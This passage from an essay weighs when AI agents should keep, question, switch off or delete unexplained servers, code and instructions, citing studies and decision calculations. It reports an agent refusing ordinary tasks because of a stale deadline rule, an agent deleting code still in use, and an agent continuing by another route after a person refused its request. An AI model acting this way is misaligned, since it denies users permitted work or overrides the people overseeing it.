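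Instructions for agents accumulate in the same way. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's lifetime. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost when someone removed at least three-quarters of a file at once, and the files then started growing again.

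Outside these mass removals, an instruction became less likely to be deleted as it aged. Suppose it has a 6% chance of deletion at the first commit after it appears, and this chance falls by 20% with each further commit, which is close to the rate of decline that Chakrabarti found. However long one waits, the chances add up to only

0.06 + 0.048 + 0.0384 + … = 0.06/0.20 = 0.30,

and about 74% of instructions are never deleted. A team that adds five per commit will see its file grow by about 3.7 per commit indefinitely. If the chance had stayed at 6%, the file would have levelled off at about 83 instructions.

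Chakrabarti argues that instructions survive because people forget why they wrote them and then don't dare to delete them. Only 0.9% of the instructions recorded a reason. The oldest instructions might also survive because they are the most useful. Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea and found it fitted the data worse, but nobody checked which of the surviving instructions were still needed.

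Testing instructions one at a time can give the wrong answer. If two of them prevent the same mistake, deleting either one alone changes nothing, but deleting both brings the mistake back. To be certain, someone would have to test every combination, and a file with the median 39 instructions has about 550 billion (2³⁹).

Testing a few suspicious rules is much cheaper. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 replays of old mistakes in ten minutes for about $3.55, and found that the causes of some rules no longer existed. The rule text in that repository had grown from 4,921 to 17,366 words in 18 days. A manual clean-up then cut it by about a third, but three weeks later it had grown by another 27%.

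One of those rules told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was close. It made Claude Sonnet 5.5 refuse 7 of the 30 replayed tasks, because the computer's clock made deadlines in the old copies look imminent. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to test the rule again. Replaying tasks won't always show whether a rule is still needed, though. One safeguard blocked a command that destroys unsaved work, and no agent tried that command in any replay.

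Agents can also carry forward mistakes in earlier agents' code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three tasks in real Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass.

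In one project, an agent had written code that split a text into lines and lost the line endings. It reused this method for the next task and failed. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code. In about two-thirds of the later tasks, the agent's own code already failed earlier tests, and agents finished with every test passing in only 1.9% of these cases. The tests were hidden, so the agents had no direct sign that the code they were building on was wrong.

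When an agent's earlier code did pass the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Success was 2.3 points higher than with the developers' code, which could easily be chance. Working code by an agent seems to be as good a starting point as working code by a person, at least over three tasks, but that doesn't make it equally good evidence of what people want.

### What agent-written code reveals about people's wishes

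RLSP depends on people's wishes having shaped the state the agent finds. If agents added much of that state without a reason, it carries less information about those wishes.

*Chesterton's Fence is no more*, a programmer's blog post, gives the example of code that retries a failed database request up to five times, waiting longer each time. The programmer would once have assumed that somebody added the retries after an outage, but a language model had written them and needlessly complicated a simple request.

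Suppose 10% of database requests need retries. Human programmers add retries to 80% of the requests that need them and 5% of those that don't, while agents add them to 90% and 60%, respectively. These figures are invented to illustrate how much a retry's author matters when judging whether it is needed. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests written by each group.

| Author | Needed retries | Unneeded retries | Chance that a retry is needed |
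|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Agents | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Both together | 170 | 585 | 23% |

The combined figure is much closer to the agents' figure because agents wrote 83% of the retries but only half of the requests. A company can therefore lose much of the information in its code well before agents write most of the code.

When agents keep nearly everything they find, survival also becomes weaker evidence that a setting is useful. Alice's intact vase was informative because she would probably have broken it if she hadn't cared about it. But a setting that has survived five edits by such agents is hardly more likely to be useful than one that has survived none.

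The request that led to the code may be better evidence. If someone asked an agent to make a program survive database outages, the retries probably serve that person's purpose, but if they asked only for a function that reads a value, the retries were probably the agent's idea. A person may have approved the change, but approving 500 lines at once is little evidence that they wanted any particular one. If companies kept these requests with the code, later agents could more easily tell what a person had asked for from what an agent had added.

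### Should agents remove whatever has no test?

*Chesterton's Fence is no more* proposes that teams write careful tests for everything that matters and then assume that "a behavior without tests is unnecessary and can be safely removed". Like the Ariane board's rule, this requires someone to justify keeping something. It would also stop agents from treating every leftover as a requirement. A test is harder to overlook than an old comment because it fails when the behaviour changes.

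The post is right that the existence of code is now weaker evidence that someone had a reason to write it, but something can rely on code even without one, so untested code isn't necessarily safe to remove. In RepoClean, the researchers hid the tests they used for scoring, so the agents often had to judge behaviour without a visible test. Kimi K3 deleted the method that the current version still used, and the proposed rule would have allowed that.

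A team that followed the proposal would have visible tests, but probably too few, because tests in real projects often miss much of the code, especially error handling. Google and Meta also rely on usage records and human reviewers when they remove dead code.

The proposal is also weaker if agents write the tests. An agent that adds needless retries can also add a test for them, which then protects them from removal. Kimi K3's test had the opposite fault of allowing a harmful deletion.

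Recording the reason when something is added may work better. Chakrabarti tested this by having agents maintain a list of instructions for another model over 51 rounds. Some agents could attach a comment to each instruction, describing the failure that had prompted it and whether the instruction had helped. Without comments, the final lists were 211% longer than a reference list. With comments, they were 1.4% longer and worked equally well, although both kinds of list met just 44% of the hidden requirements.

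The comments have to be accurate. In a shorter version of the experiment, some agents saw comments from a different task. They cut their lists at least as much as agents with the right comments, but the instructions that remained met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements.

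## When to leave, ask, switch off or remove

After investigating the unlabelled server, the agent has to decide what to do with it. For this it needs p, the probability that removing the server would do harm. Removal could do harm if the server was set up deliberately and is still in use, or if it exists by accident but something relies on it. The earlier calculation put p at about 32%.

The decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. As an illustration, suppose the company will replace its whole cloud setup in 15 months, so removing the server now saves $600 in bills. Deleting a server that someone needs destroys data and costs $200,000. Switching it off instead costs $2,000 in disruption before staff restart it. Asking costs $100 of people's time, and we assume for now that the answer is always true. If switching the server off or asking shows that nobody needs it, the agent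 deletes it.

| Action | Nobody needs the server | Someone needs it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Delete it | +$600 | −$200,000 | 600 − 200,600p |
| Switch it off first | +$600 | −$2,000 | 600 − 2,600p |
| Ask first | +$500 | −$100 | 500 − 600p |

Deleting is better than leaving only if 600 − 200,600p is above 0, so p must be below 600/200,600, or about 0.3%. Even then, switching the server off first is at least as good, because in this version the test costs nothing if the server is useless.

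Switching off beats asking if

600 − 2,600p > 500 − 600p, so 100 > 2,000p, so p < 5%.

Asking is better than leaving the server alone if 500 − 600p is above 0, which means p is below 5/6, or about 83%. The agent should therefore switch the server off if p is below 5%, ask if p is between 5% and 83%, and leave the server alone if p is above 83%. At 32%, asking gains $308 on average, while switching off loses $232 and deleting loses about $63,600.

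A side-effect penalty is a crude form of this rule. The penalty is the same for deleting any server, whereas the rule multiplies the harm by p.

The range of p in which asking is best narrows as the cost of a question rises. If a question costs $300 instead of $100, asking is best only when p is between 15% and 50%. Above about $460, asking is never best, and the agent should switch the server off if p is below 23% and otherwise leave it.

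*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The agent should ask only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. If p is 4%, switching off is worth $496, and knowing the truth would raise this to $576. The answer is therefore worth $80, so the agent shouldn't pay $100 for it.

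Dong and colleagues had language models apply the rule to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed level, which ignores what is at stake. With the figures above, 96% confidence that nobody needs the server is enough to justify switching it off, if doing so would reliably reveal a need, but far too little to justify deleting it.

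### When the test or the answer is wrong

The 5% threshold assumes that a switch-off always reveals a real need. For a job that runs once a year, a 90-day switch-off at a random time misses it with probability 0.75. If the agent then deletes the server, the expected loss when someone needs it is

0.25 × 2,000 + 0.75 × 200,000 = $150,500.

Asking is now better whenever 150,500p is more than 100, which is when p is above 0.07%. Much smaller error rates also matter.

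| Chance that the switch-off misses a real need | Asking is better than switching off if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 75% | 0.07% |

Almost all of this loss comes from the deletion, so the agent can avoid it by keeping the disk longer. Leaving the server stopped for a year costs $80 in disk rent, and any yearly job on it will come due and fail in that time. If somebody notices the failure, the expected result is 520 − 2,520p, and when p is below about 1%, switching off is again better than asking.

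Answers can be wrong too. At a p of 32%, the $308 gain from asking disappears if people wrongly say "nobody needs it" about just one needed server in 200. An agent that gets a "no" should therefore still switch the server off before deleting it. Suppose people miss 5% of real needs, and the agent follows each "no" with a year-long switch-off. The expected result is

−100 + 0.68 × 520 − 0.32 × 0.05 × 2,000 ≈ $222.

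Deleting the server straight after the same unreliable answer would lose about $2,900 on average. The two checks work well together because asking identifies most of the real needs at low cost, and switching the server off first limits the cost of the remaining mistakes.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar problem, whether to build on wilderness. Nobody knows exactly what the land is worth in its natural state, but people may learn more later, and building on it is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn gives preservation extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They called this quasi-option value.

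Suppose it is June, and the agent puts the probability p that the unlabelled server is needed at only 0.2%. Deleting it now is worth about $199, which is better than keeping it permanently. But the agent could also leave the server running until January and watch whether anyone uses it for the year-end accounts. Seven more months cost $280, so deleting a useless server in January saves only $320. If the agent knows by then whether the server is needed, waiting is worth 0.998 × 320, or about $319, which is better than deleting now.

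An agent that ignored the chance to learn would wrongly delete the server in June. It would see no value in waiting, because it would expect to face the same 0.2% risk in January for a smaller saving. The quasi-option value is the $319 that learning adds to the option of waiting. *Information and the concept of option value* distinguishes this from the value of information in the whole decision, which is only about $120 here because an agent that could learn nothing would still have made $199 by deleting at once.

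Waiting helps only if the agent will know more later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that there is "nothing to be gained by delay" if the ignorance can't be resolved. If the server keeps no logs and nobody plans to look at it in January, the agent will know no more by then, and keeping the server will have cost $280. Paying to keep a standby database that is rarely needed is just as unlikely to show why it exists.

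An agent can also learn by acting, as long as someone can correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by giving an action extra value if the user may respond with a correction. Switching off the server in January works this way, because the agent learns from the complaint what the server is for. If the agent deleted the server instead, the same complaint would come too late.

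The distinction between reversible and irreversible actions isn't sharp. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. If the accounts are late because the server was off, restarting it doesn't undo the delay. This is why the calculation above assigns the switch-off a cost of $2,000. An agent that classed every restartable service as safe to stop would stop too many of them.

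### The cost of asking about everything

When p is 32%, the rule is to ask about each unlabelled server, and a large company may have hundreds. Pricing each question at $100 assumes that people have time to answer and will think about each one as carefully as the last.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in records or request from the person, and it can work on other parts of its task in the meantime. The paper simulates 864 cases with three or four tasks and adds up penalties for delays, searches and interruptions. Agents that always asked and never searched had a total penalty that was on average 30.9% higher than under the best possible policy. The difference was 6.3% when the person was always available and 60.1% when they were available only a quarter of the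 time.

Searching once before every question was even worse on average, at 43.1% above the best policy, partly because it delayed questions that the person could have answered immediately. In the model, an agent with other work to do should often ask early, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent cutting a cloud bill could ask about the server, then work on other machines and search the company's code until the reply arrives.

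The order in which a person should answer agents' questions depends on what else is waiting. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, question A is urgent but has a 75% chance of being answerable from the records, while B is less urgent and has only a 10% chance, so the person should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, they should start with B instead, because if a search of the records answers A, they will be free to take the third. Agents that rank their questions separately can therefore waste the time of a person they share, even if each agent's ranking is sensible.

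Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct, but people who get many requests seem to check each one less carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to take a single action. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

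The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than engineers who were. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within sessions suggests that repeated requests make people less attentive.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real projects. The researchers followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents, and compared the earliest tenth of the reviews with the latest tenth. Approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. The researchers couldn't rule this out because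 they had no measure of the code's quality.

An approval from a tired reviewer is very weak evidence. If the reviewer approves every harmless deletion and 95% of harmful ones, their approval lowers p only from 32% to 31%. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive information value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Here the approval gives the agent permission, but the permission shouldn't make it more confident that the deletion is safe.

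*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for approval, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. It suggests stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. An agent told to keep a server should also keep its disk and network address.

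An agent may do better to ask fewer, larger questions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections were probably about taste or priorities, but they suggest that people do read plans. An agent with 40 unlabelled servers could send each team one list and ask which machines it uses and for what. Answering that takes more thought than "May I delete this?", which is easy to approve by reflex.

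### Arguments for keeping what exists

When an agent has almost no evidence from which to estimate p, it can presume that whatever exists probably has a use. Political thinkers and social scientists have argued for this presumption about laws and customs, and some of their arguments apply to software better than others.

The British politician Edmund Burke defended inherited institutions in his 1790 attack on the French Revolution, *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. In extracts published as *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, he writes that a state's prosperity may depend on "obscure and almost latent causes", and that no one lives long enough to learn them all. He therefore urges "infinite caution" before pulling down something that has served society tolerably well for ages. He adds in the full book that a furious mob can pull down more in half an hour than careful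 people can build in a hundred years.

Hidden dependencies are latent causes in Burke's sense. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and without a backup the data is much harder to restore than to delete. The difference is small for code, which an engineer can restore from its version history almost as fast as an agent can delete it. Burke also assumes that the institution has visibly served a purpose. A company that produces its accounts every year has good evidence that its systems work as a whole, but only weak evidence that it needs any particular server, since many servers do nothing.

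The economist Friedrich Hayek argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and is "not given to anyone in its totality". If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise on it, though hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek extends this to language and much of our cultural inheritance, arguing that by following rules whose meaning we don't understand, we benefit from knowledge we don't individually have.

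A time limit that ten teams have adjusted over five years may reflect failures that no single engineer remembers, much as a price reflects information that no single buyer or seller has. But prices stay current because people keep responding to them, while a server that nobody has touched since its first week reflects, at most, what one person knew three years ago.

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts, and he denied claiming that the system that had evolved must be the best one. His argument therefore supports asking the people who work with the server more than it supports leaving the server alone. A company could also charge the $480 a year to whichever team wants to keep the server. A team that knows it needs the server would probably pay, but a team that depends on it without knowing would not.

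#### Manioc and delayed harm

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a practice that people could easily have abandoned, with terrible results. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces his account. Bitter varieties of manioc (cassava), a starchy root, release cyanide when eaten. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

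Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Henrich imagines a mother who concludes that the processing has no other purpose and drops the other steps. Her food tastes fine and she has more time for her children, but years later her family develops the symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning. She has in effect switched off the other steps as a test, but judged the result far too early to see the harm. Henrich concludes that people often do better to trust an inherited practice than to reason about each step, because generations of copying healthier and more successful families have given the practice benefits that no one fully understands.

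Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans follow the procedure on faith. The laborious early steps obviously reduce bitterness and prevent acute poisoning. The last step is a wait that takes little effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether the wait changed the food. Dufour replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture people prefer. Mercier and Morin acknowledge that the Tukanoans may have come to like this taste because they grew up with it.

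If they are right, the example poses a different problem for an agent. Someone who asked why the mixture must sit for two days would get a sincere and correct answer about taste. That person could then satisfy Chesterton's condition, decide that taste doesn't matter to them, and remove the step that protects them. Similarly, an engineer might explain that a two-second delay keeps a log readable, without knowing that it also keeps the program below a supplier's request limit.

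Henrich's argument also depends on a process that removes bad practices. Families that processed manioc badly became ill, and others stopped copying them. Few companies fail because they kept a useless server, so a server's survival doesn't show that such a process is at work. Error handling in an old and widely used program is more likely to have been shaped by one, because developers have often added it after real failures. Even a working selection process favours only what helps the group survive, as noted on the Notre Dame page, and wasteful or unjust practices can survive too.

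### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People also keep things out of status quo bias, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. The paper cites a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had very reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the first group's.

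Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask whether they think decreasing it would be bad too. If they do, they are claiming that the present value is better than anything near it. Only a few possible values can have this property, so they should explain why the present one does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

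Suppose an engineer objects to changing a 37-second time limit to either 30 or 45 seconds. One good reason would be that someone measured response times and found 37 to be best. This resembles an argument Bostrom and Ord discuss for biological traits, that evolution has already tuned them. Another good reason would be that other programs have settings that match the 37 and would have to change too. The engineer could also argue that a new value would gain little and might cause an outage. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, which is the same comparison as in the calculation with p.

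They also describe a double reversal test. Suppose requests to a supplier normally take 20 seconds and the time limit is 37, which leaves a margin of 17. The supplier slows down to 27 seconds, so the engineer raises the limit to 44 to keep the same margin. Later the supplier returns to 20 seconds, and the margin grows to 24. If lowering the limit again would be a bad idea, there is a strong case that 44 would have been better from the start. The test depends on whether lowering the limit would be good, not on whether anyone does it, since people may leave it at 44 only because they have forgotten about it.

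The tests work for quantities that can go up or down, such as time limits, storage periods and server size, but not for deciding whether to delete the unlabelled server, which either exists or doesn't. Asking whether anyone would create the server today if it didn't exist is also unreliable. Nobody would pay for a machine of unknown purpose, so an agent relying on this question would delete everything unexplained, including the server that produces the accounts.

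The reversal test also doesn't show which value is best. An engineer who can't defend 37 seconds may be biased, but the number may still be right if it came from response times measured by someone who has since left. In software, an agent can often check by trying 30 and 45 seconds on a test copy, which is rarely possible for the social reforms that interested Bostrom and Ord.

### How strong the presumption should be

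With the figures above, a p of just 1% is enough to rule out irreversible deletion, so an agent can decide against it without presuming that most existing things are useful. That presumption matters more for choosing among the other options, where p can range from a few percent to over 80%.

The presumption that an existing state matters should be strong when people have repeatedly examined it and kept it, its failure would be silent or delayed, and nobody who understands it is available. Old encryption code meets all of these conditions, and the Debian developers should have presumed that their unexplained line mattered. A strong presumption also makes sense if removal would gain very little. If removing a server would save only $90, a question that costs $100 isn't worth asking, and the agent should leave the server alone unless p is low enough to switch it off safely.

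An unused function in a well-tested program needs much less protection. The agent can restore it from the version history, a missing function usually causes an obvious error, and the agent may be able to ask its author. The presumption in favor of leaving something alone is also weak if it exists by default or an earlier agent added it without being asked.

The burden of proof should be reversed when keeping something is itself dangerous. Suppose an abandoned server gets no security updates, and the expected cost of a break-in over the next 15 months is $6,250. This raises the value of removing the server, if nobody needs it, from $600 to $6,850. A reliable switch-off then beats leaving the server alone at any p below 77%, up from 23%. The Ariane board's rule against running unneeded software in flight reflects the same reasoning.

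A company can also agree on a rule that makes owners responsible for saying what they still need. If everyone knows that test servers expire after 30 days unless someone renews them, a server that nobody renewed is probably unwanted. But someone whose script fetches a file from that server may never have seen the renewal reminder, so the company should still stop the server for a while before deleting its disk.
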